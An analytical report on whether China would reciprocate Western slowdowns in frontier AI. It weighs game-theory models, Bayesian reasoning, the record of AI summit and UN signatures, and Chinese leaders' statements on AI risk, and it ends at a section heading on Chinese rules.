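# Would China reciprocate Western restraint in frontier AI? The evidence

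## What reciprocity would mean and how evidence can bear on it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The United States and China lead in building them, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. In 2026, many employees of American AI companies, and then several chief executives, called for slower frontier development because they feared that the models were improving faster than anyone's ability to control them. Opponents of a slowdown often answer that China would not join it, so the West would give up its lead without making the world safer.

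Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and head of the American side in AI talks with Beijing, argued against a pause on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The quotation comes from *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report from the Center for American Progress that favours talks with China about the speed of AI development. A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Donald Trump defied the industry's calls for regulation, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

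These remarks depend to different degrees on what China would do. Bessent based his refusal on a prediction about Chinese behaviour, so if the prediction is false, his stated reason no longer holds. The Center for American Progress also noted this, and added that the US might not change its position even if China cooperated. Trump's remark hardly depends on the prediction, because if the winner takes everything, a country has reason to race even against a rival that has stopped.

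The argument also benefits the people who make it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how officials and companies, above all in the United States and China, cite the foreign rival as a reason to drop safety rules at home. Companies gain freedom from oversight, and politicians gain a simple story. The prediction about China could still be correct, but officials repeating it often is poor evidence for it.

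### What China might match

Reciprocity here means that China adopts comparable restraint because the West does, or on condition that the West does. Restraint means developing or releasing frontier AI more slowly, or under stricter conditions, than one could. It can take at least four quite different forms, some of which require giving up much more than others.

A government can set conditions on release, as the United States has already done. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. A Chinese equivalent might be an order to withhold an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies have built much of their international reach on such models, so the order would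 hurt them.

Testing before release requires a developer to give up much less, because it can keep building the next model while it tests. Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries would exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Limits on particular capabilities would go further. Both sides might agree, for example, not to build models that can carry out large cyberattacks unaided, without restricting other AI development. They might also slow or halt training itself, which is what "pause" usually suggests and what most people have in mind when they say China would refuse. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has no agreed standard for a slower pace, which might mean capability thresholds,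 a cap on the computing power used for new models, or a different split of resources between running current systems and developing their successors.

So a Chinese rule that requires testing is weak evidence about whether Beijing would halt a training run. Even if Beijing refused outright to halt training, it might still accept a ban on certain cyber capabilities.

Who moves first, and on what terms, matters just as much. Under unilateral restraint, the West slows down without any promise that China will follow. Under a negotiated arrangement, each side slows only if the other does. A government could reasonably decline to follow unilateral restraint but accept a negotiated arrangement. Johnson seems to allow for this. In the same remarks in which he rejected a moratorium, he said he was sure that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another". In June, Bessent called China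 getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He told the same audience that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. If he is right, a unilateral slowdown that let China catch up would weaken China's motive to negotiate. His claim does not imply that China would refuse a deal while it was behind.

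Under the definition, Chinese restraint also counts as reciprocity only if it happens because of Western restraint. China might slow down for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. It might also be a fast follower, a state that lets others open the frontier and then copies quickly. A fast follower slows when the leader slows because there is less to copy, and to an outside observer this would look like reciprocity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence, but a country that is not racing now may still decline to commit to future limits.

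### Two games

Game theory offers a compact way to describe the disagreement. Suppose the West and China each choose either to restrain frontier AI or to race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference, and their even spacing is for convenience. Each cell of the tables lists the West's payoff first and China's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and lone restraint 1.

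| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **West restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **West races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the West restrains, China gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the West races, China gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. China does one point better by racing in both cases, so it races whatever the West does, and Bessent is right. Both sides end up with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

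In an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the only difference is that joint restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **West restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **West races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here China's best choice depends on what it expects the West to do. Let *p* be the probability Beijing assigns to the West actually showing restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to China, or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore worth more when *p* is above one half. With these payoffs China prefers mutual restraint, and it restrains if it thinks the West is more likely than not to do the same.

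In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use slightly different numbers to explain what would move a government from the first table to the second. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.) They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of joint racing, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. This does not change either side's best move. Racing alone still beats joint restraint, so both sides still race, though the result is now worse for both. The dilemma weakens when they also lower the value of racing alone. They doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, since a rival a little way behind could steal the model, copy it or sabotage the data centre. They then raise the value of joint restraint to reflect the safety benefits of cooperation, which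 produces an assurance game. A government's move to the second table therefore depends on how much it believes a solo lead is worth, and general alarm about AI is not enough to bring it about.

The paper argues about what states' real interests are. Beijing may rank its interests differently, and its own ranking would determine its behaviour.

Reciprocity is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the same two players meet repeatedly. Each can restrain for as long as the other does and race permanently after a betrayal. With the payoffs above, this arrangement is stable if each side puts the chance of a further round at one half or more, because a steady 3 is then worth at least as much as a single 4 followed by 2s. Arms control between enemies may rest on something like this. But a country that expects the first AGI to decide the contest expects no further round, so the threat of later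 retaliation gives it no reason to restrain.

The games also require different kinds of agreement. Verification, meaning checking that the other side is keeping its word, raises *p*, and in an assurance game that can be enough. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, verification achieves nothing by itself because China would race even if it were certain of Western restraint, so an agreement also needs penalties. A sanction that took more than one point off the value of racing alone would turn the first table into an assurance game.

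### Telling the games apart

The most direct test would be for the West to stop frontier training and see how China responded, but no Western government has halted it. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after security incidents in July 2026 but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. The remaining evidence is indirect. The most obvious piece, that both countries are pressing ahead, doesn't show whether this is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who distrust each other race in both. The distrust can also reinforce itself, because each time a senior American says that the United States cannot pause, Beijing has a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the belief in an inevitable race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

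It would be more telling to see how Beijing's conduct changes as its confidence in Western restraint changes. If Beijing sees an assurance game, it should ask what binds American companies, work on verification methods, and take steps of its own after American steps it can observe. If it sees a prisoner's dilemma, it should treat Western restraint as a chance to pull ahead, and lose interest in verification once that would mean inspections of Chinese data centres.

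China's intentions can be hard to infer from its statements. Before talks planned for September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two conditions for discussing AI rules with the United States. Washington should separate security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. A wary player in an assurance game would ask for this, but so would a racer that wanted to stall, because setting conditions does not commit it to anything. The Center for American Progress argues that American companies already face release limits, state investigations and, under an Illinois law, audits from 2028, so that much of the second condition is close to being met. If so, Beijing's actions once it is met will be better evidence of its intentions than the post.

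Payoffs can also shift. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects the current rivalry and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and how far to update

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. The second table suggests that cheap talk is unreliable even in an assurance game, where both sides want the same outcome. A China that had decided to race would still prefer Western restraint, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 2. China therefore has a motive to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

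A costly signal is an act that a state with no intention of restraint would lose a lot by imitating, and more than a sincere state would. A censorship rule for chatbots may cost Chinese companies a great deal and still not be evidence of reciprocity, because the Communist Party wants such a rule anyway. Halting a promising training run would be better evidence, because a state intent on racing would be giving up what it values most.

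Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that China would reciprocate divided by the probability that it is a racer, both judged before seeing the new evidence. A racer is a state that puts being the first to reach AGI ahead of its other aims. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if China is a reciprocator divided by its probability if China is a racer. The figures below are invented for illustration and start from prior odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that China would reciprocate.

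| Invented example | Probability if reciprocator | Probability if racer | Likelihood ratio | New chance of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China signs a declaration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 27% |
| China declines to sign | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| China halts a training run | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 67% |
| China halts no training run | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 20% |

A racer would sign the declaration almost as readily as a reciprocator, so a signature barely changes the odds of reciprocity, while the halted run multiplies them by six. With these numbers, a refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, because either type would rarely refuse something that requires no sacrifice. The absence of a halted run is only mild evidence against reciprocity, since even a sincere reciprocator would seldom halt first.

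Someone who starts far more sceptical, at odds of 1 to 20, would reach only 23% after the halted run. People can disagree about the prior and still agree about which evidence is strong, but they have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Ten declarations with a ratio of 1.125 each would multiply the odds by more than three if they were independent, but a government that signs the first to improve its image will probably sign the other nine for the same reason.

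The split into two types is crude. A fast follower fits neither type, and a government may be willing to reciprocate on testing but not on training.

### Who speaks for China

The likelihood ratio also depends on who spoke or acted. Only the Party leadership, under Xi Jinping, could commit China to slow its frontier AI. Ministries carry out policy and defend it in public, each within its own area. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry's spokesperson described the American debate as "fear-mongering". The commerce ministry, which handles trade disputes, attacked his essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the essay had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. Both ministries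 were officially replying to a foreign businessman, and a leadership open to a deal between governments could have authorised either reply.

Companies train the models and could choose to stop a training run themselves. A company's promise is evidence about that company, and about the state only to the extent that the state requires or enforces it.

Statements by expert advisers are the easiest evidence to over-read. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "Development is paramount". In September, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who saw both American positions, for and against a slowdown,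 as ways to contain China. The leadership may listen to such people, and their views may show which opinions are safe to air. But they cannot commit the state, and neither can Chinese scientists who warn about losing control of AI. China would have experts of both kinds whether it meant to reciprocate or to race.

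## What China signed at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since November 2023, alongside a separate series on military AI. Each summit ended with at least one document and a list of the countries that endorsed it, so anyone can check what China agreed to. None of these documents is legally binding.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named "unintended issues of control" as one possible cause.

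The signatories committed to much less than that language might suggest, and none promised to delay, withhold or cap anything. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to support a research network, and to write risk-based domestic policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities.

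On the second day, a smaller group issued a more specific statement about testing frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, including the United States and Britain, plus the EU and ten companies. It does not list China or any Chinese company. But India, Brazil and fifteen other countries that had joined the main declaration are also missing, so we can infer little about China in particular from its absence.

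### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two main government texts and a separate company pledge, each with its own signatories, so it is easy to confuse who signed what.

The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, came out of a virtual session on 21 May. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), its signatories were the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. They supported creating AI safety institutes, and in an annex they set out an ambition to link them in a network "among key partners". China did not sign, but the declaration looks more like an agreement within a group of partners than an open invitation that China turned down.

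The following day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, with the United States and Britain again among the signatories. China did not sign, although its officials attended in person and joined that day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, Ireland and China did not sign the ministerial statement.

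The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. They set no thresholds or penalties. But once governments agree on a threshold, outsiders can measure a country's models against it, and the Bletchley Declaration contained no standard they could use like this. The British government's account gives no reason for China's absence.

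The companies' pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, comes closer to restraint than anything the governments signed. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. One of the sixteen was Zhipu, a Chinese start-up. Its chief executive called AI safety a "crucial responsibility" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

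Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign in Seoul (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer writes that their absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". He doesn't settle on a cause, but two of his observations might explain it. Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an idea before they converge with the international one, as seventeen companies did with a similar pledge in December 2024. Red lines for dangerous capabilities could also have seemed too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer uses this last point to explain why the two pledges differ, so applying it to the companies' absence from Seoul is an inference.

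Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), so the statement that only Zhipu signed is also out of date. Three of the twenty signatories are now Chinese. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, lists the twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The list includes none of the three Chinese signatories, and it also lacks five non-Chinese ones, including France's Mistral.

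### Paris and New Delhi

The sides reversed positions in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported. The signatories wanted AI to be sustainable as well as "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The priorities Reuters quoted from the text did not include the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring to Paris. The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interest.

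Signing was useful to Beijing. Within days, the state-run China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the American absence increased the relevance of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. This was the broadest coalition of the four summits, but it agreed to less than any of the earlier ones. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it doesn't mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. Its signatories "take note" of platforms, charters and playbooks, nearly all of them explicitly voluntary. Governments at Bletchley had called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they wrote that deepening their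 understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

### The military summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China's position has shifted more in this series than in the one that began at Bletchley.

At the first meeting, in The Hague, 57 states agreed on a Call to Action. They included China, the United States and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The text asked governments to put the subject higher on the political agenda and to support further initiatives. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called the text "modest" and reported that China had recommended working through the UN.

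The second meeting took place in Seoul in September 2024, with Britain among the co-hosts. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that government representatives described the blueprint as "more action-oriented" than the 2023 text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives two explanations for China's refusal: some observers suspected that Beijing wanted a free hand to compete with the American military, and China prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it sees as dominated by the West. India and Israel also attended without signing.

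One clause of the blueprint that may have mattered called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons (REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*). France and Britain describe their own policy in the same words. Two months after the blueprint, China and the United States jointly affirmed a narrower principle, human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". An early-warning system that uses AI to warn a leader of incoming missiles would plausibly fall under the blueprint's clause, but the joint statement does not cover it.

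At the third meeting, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the outcome. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries that did, including Britain, out of 85 that attended. The drafters wanted to move towards "operationalization" of the earlier principles (REAIM, 2026). But they left out any demand for human control over nuclear decisions, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. That demand therefore can't be the whole reason China stays away. *Beijing Daily* attributed the American refusal to Washington's fear that international rules would slow its deployment of new weapons and erode its lead, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A similar fear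 could explain China's refusal.

### Votes at the United Nations

China says it prefers the UN, and it has been more accommodating there. In March 2024 it was one of 123 co-sponsors of an American-led General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July the United States supported a Chinese-led resolution urging rich countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Neither resolution restricts AI development.

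The UN votes of December 2025 are more informative. Resolution 80/58, on military AI, passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar text the year before (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The resolution required only an informal exchange of views in Geneva, which took place in June 2026 without the United States (Klare, 2026).

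In Resolution 80/23, the Assembly went further and demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. China must have abstained, since it was not among the nine and RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

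In February 2026 the Assembly also approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

### Does the text decide, or the company?

This record could mean that China signs general principles and avoids anything specific, or that it looks mainly at who is hosting and who else is signing. The table leaves out the two texts from the smaller group of Western partners, which China probably had no real chance to sign.

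| Text | Organisers | Most concrete element | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 (military) | Netherlands, South Korea | Call for responsible use | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Britain | Shared research on frontier risks | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial, 2024 | South Korea, Britain | Plan to define severe-risk thresholds | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 (military) | South Korea, Netherlands and others | Human control over actions informing nuclear use | Yes | No |
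| Paris, 2025 | France, India | Broad principles | No | Yes |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | General Assembly | Human control over nuclear command systems | Against | Abstained |
| A Coruña, 2026 (military) | Spain | Steps to apply earlier principles | No | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Voluntary platforms | Yes | Yes |

Whether the United States signed a summit text is a poor predictor of whether China did. The two countries made the same choice on four of the seven texts and opposite choices on three, about what would be expected by chance.

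The host doesn't explain much either. Britain got China's signature at Bletchley and failed to get it for the ministerial statement in Seoul half a year later. The Netherlands and South Korea got it in The Hague and lost it at the next meeting of the same series. In both cases the organisers overlapped and the text became more concrete. These are the best comparisons the record offers, and they favour the view that China avoids specifics. (They aren't controlled experiments, of course: the state of relations with Washington may have changed between meetings as well.)

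Frank language about danger also doesn't seem to put Beijing off. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains much more alarming statements than the ministers' plan for thresholds. In Seoul, China avoided a step towards a standard that others could hold it to.

The host may still matter in another way, because Western governments or their allies organised the meetings that produced almost every concrete text. The list therefore can't show how China would respond to a specific limit drafted in a forum it trusts. The nearest thing to a test is Resolution 80/23, a specific demand made at the UN that China declined to support. But no other nuclear-armed state supported it either, and China only abstained, while the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The joint nuclear statement with the United States shows that Beijing can accept a specific commitment, at least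 a narrow one negotiated directly with its main rival.

The A Coruña declaration fits neither reading very well. It was weaker than its drafters' own expert commission had wanted, and China still did not sign. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. China may have seen little to gain from a declaration that the United States was not signing either.

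### What a refusal would have cost

None of these texts required anyone to slow down, but refusing the general ones would have had drawbacks for China. In Paris it would have given up an easy contrast with the United States. In New Delhi it would have stood apart from a long list of developing countries, whose interests it had championed at the UN. China would have signed both whether it was set on racing or ready to reciprocate.

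The refusals deserve a bit more weight, but not much. Beijing seems to have faced no consequences for staying off the ministerial statement in Seoul. The British government welcomed China's participation in the same press release that listed the signatories, and said it looked forward to more. Nine months later, a Chinese vice premier addressed the Paris summit. Signing would have meant helping to define thresholds in a group made up largely of America's partners. A government intent on racing would want to avoid that, but a government willing to accept limits might also prefer to negotiate them directly with Washington, where it could ask for something in return.

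The earlier Bayes' rule example assumed that China would rarely refuse to sign, whether it was reciprocating or racing. That looks wrong for Seoul. Suppose the probability of not signing the ministerial statement was 0.5 for a reciprocating China and 0.6 for a racing China (these numbers are also invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 0.83, and a 25% chance of reciprocity falls only to 22%.

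China's absence from the Seoul statement does not prove that it would never accept limits, just as the American refusal to sign in Paris does not prove that about the United States. The United States signed in Seoul, refused in Paris after a change of president, and signed again in New Delhi. It also reversed its UN vote on military AI within a year.

Zhipu's signature could in principle have mattered more than any government's, because keeping the promise might one day require the company to abandon a model. But the promise only applies above thresholds that each company sets for itself. Until Zhipu publishes its thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell when it would have to abandon a model.

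## What Chinese leaders say about AI risk and what their rules require

Chinese leaders' speeches and domestic rules show which AI risks worry them and what they make companies do about those risks more directly than the summit statements, whose wording China negotiated with other countries. Since late 2023, the speeches have moved closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers, but the rules have changed much less and still deal mainly with what AI services tell the public.

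Translation makes the speeches harder to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually suggests keeping a model from doing harm, and "AI security" suggests keeping out hackers and spies. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean either, or may mean protecting the Communist Party from hostile opinion. In July 2024, for instance, the Party's Central Committee decided to set up oversight systems for AI, and two fair translations of the decision differ. The official English text gives the systems' purpose as "the safety of artificial intelligence", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) refers to an "AI security supervision system".

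"Loss of control" is just as loose. Western safety researchers use it to mean that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), has no settled technical meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition in the Chinese literature on AI, so it uses the everyday sense, in which either something stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. Under the first meaning, a chatbot that repeats forbidden political opinions is already out of control.

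### What the leaders have said

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The official English version (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The phrase appears in a sentence about explainable models and accurate data, next to a proposal to test AI according to its level of risk. Much of the rest concerns relations between states. Beijing objected to countries using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in each other's affairs, and to "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing it. It also wanted "equal emphasis on development and security", where the Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, can also mean "safety". Human control was therefore an official aim from the start, but the initiative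 does not describe how people might lose it.

The July 2024 decision came from the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The sixty-item document has half a sentence on AI oversight, in an item that also covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. This placement suggests that the drafters saw AI as one more hazard for regulators to watch, which would still matter, since drug regulators do keep products off the market. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that some observers expected the decision to lead the government to build up its own frontier safety work, but months passed without clear signs of an institute to do it.

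At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, compared AI to a car on an expressway. He said the driver won't feel safe accelerating without a working brake. But he also said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). AI would become a "gray rhino", a large danger in plain view, he warned, if countries competed without order. He wanted the UN to write the rules and cited its work on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

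Of these statements, Ding's comes closest to describing an assurance game, because he identified the race itself as the danger. But he could have said this whether or not China intended to restrain itself.

Three months later Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018 according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The official summary, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), has nineteen paragraphs, only one of them about risk. Xi spent most of the session on chips, basic research, data, talent and finance, and wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage". He also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The summary does not specify which risks these systems should cover.

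In January 2026 Xi addressed the Politburo on future industries, a group of emerging technologies that the state wants to cultivate. The summary released the next day, reproduced in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only "related risks". About four months later *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, printed the speech. In that version Xi tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, listing loss of control over technology first, ahead of ethical lapses and misuse of data. Whoever wrote the January summary may have left the phrase out, or an editor may have added it to the speech before publication. Either way, the Party had decided by the summer to make it public.

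Xi is first known to have used the term "loss of control" about AI in particular on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Near the end of the speech, he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Full text*, 2026). Earlier in the speech, he asked them to keep AI "always under human control", repeating the 2023 wording, and to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks".

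Loss of control was still a small part of a speech about opportunity. Risk was the second of Xi's four main points, after innovation and open-source development. Under the same point, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty. She thinks Beijing took frontier risks more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier, but leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic.

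Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI specifically, but she is cautious about its meaning. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. To her, a Party journal essay published the day before the speech seemed to favour a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI.

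### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same speech, Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement the day before Xi spoke (Henan government, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026).

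Xi presented WAICO as a response to the developing world, and the promises he made alongside it were all about spreading AI, with none that would limit anyone's models. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. It would also open centres for AI applications with six groups of states, including the African Union and BRICS, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another of the DigiChina contributors, describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get poorer countries using Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining real support.

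WAICO might still produce useful evidence, since it gives China a forum it trusts outside the UN. If members proposed common tests for dangerous capabilities there, Beijing could hardly object that the West had written the rules.

### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in the internet regulator's magazine, in which he named six risks. The Chinese text of the list shows how much the word *anquan* can cover.

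Chen listed political security first. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China now use AI products, and that hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. The second risk is hacking, where he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attacks are becoming automated. The third is espionage, along with careless users who feed sensitive data to foreign AI products. The fourth is that "certain countries" use blacklists and technology controls to hold others back. The last two are disruption to social governance and changes in warfare.

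The list omits loss of control. Chen came closest to it under social governance, where he mentioned opaque algorithms, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and laws that lag behind the technology. He also discussed a popular kind of open-source AI agent that can operate a user's device, but the danger he described was that outsiders could take it over remotely. In nearly every item, a person or a foreign state does the damage. Slower frontier development might help with the second risk but would do little about the first or the fourth.

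This does not prove that the leadership had dropped the worry Xi raised in July, since a counterintelligence chief's job is to focus on enemies. In April, Chen had already published a list of six threats to China, including subversion, separatism and the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). In September he also quoted at length Xi's general line that innovation is the driving force and security the "baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation (2026). But Chen's priorities still matter because his ministry would help enforce any serious limit on Chinese AI.

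China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister wanted stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and faster work on specific laws for AI research, development and use. He was still calling for such a platform seventeen months after Xi asked for monitoring and early warning in April 2025.

### What the rules make companies do

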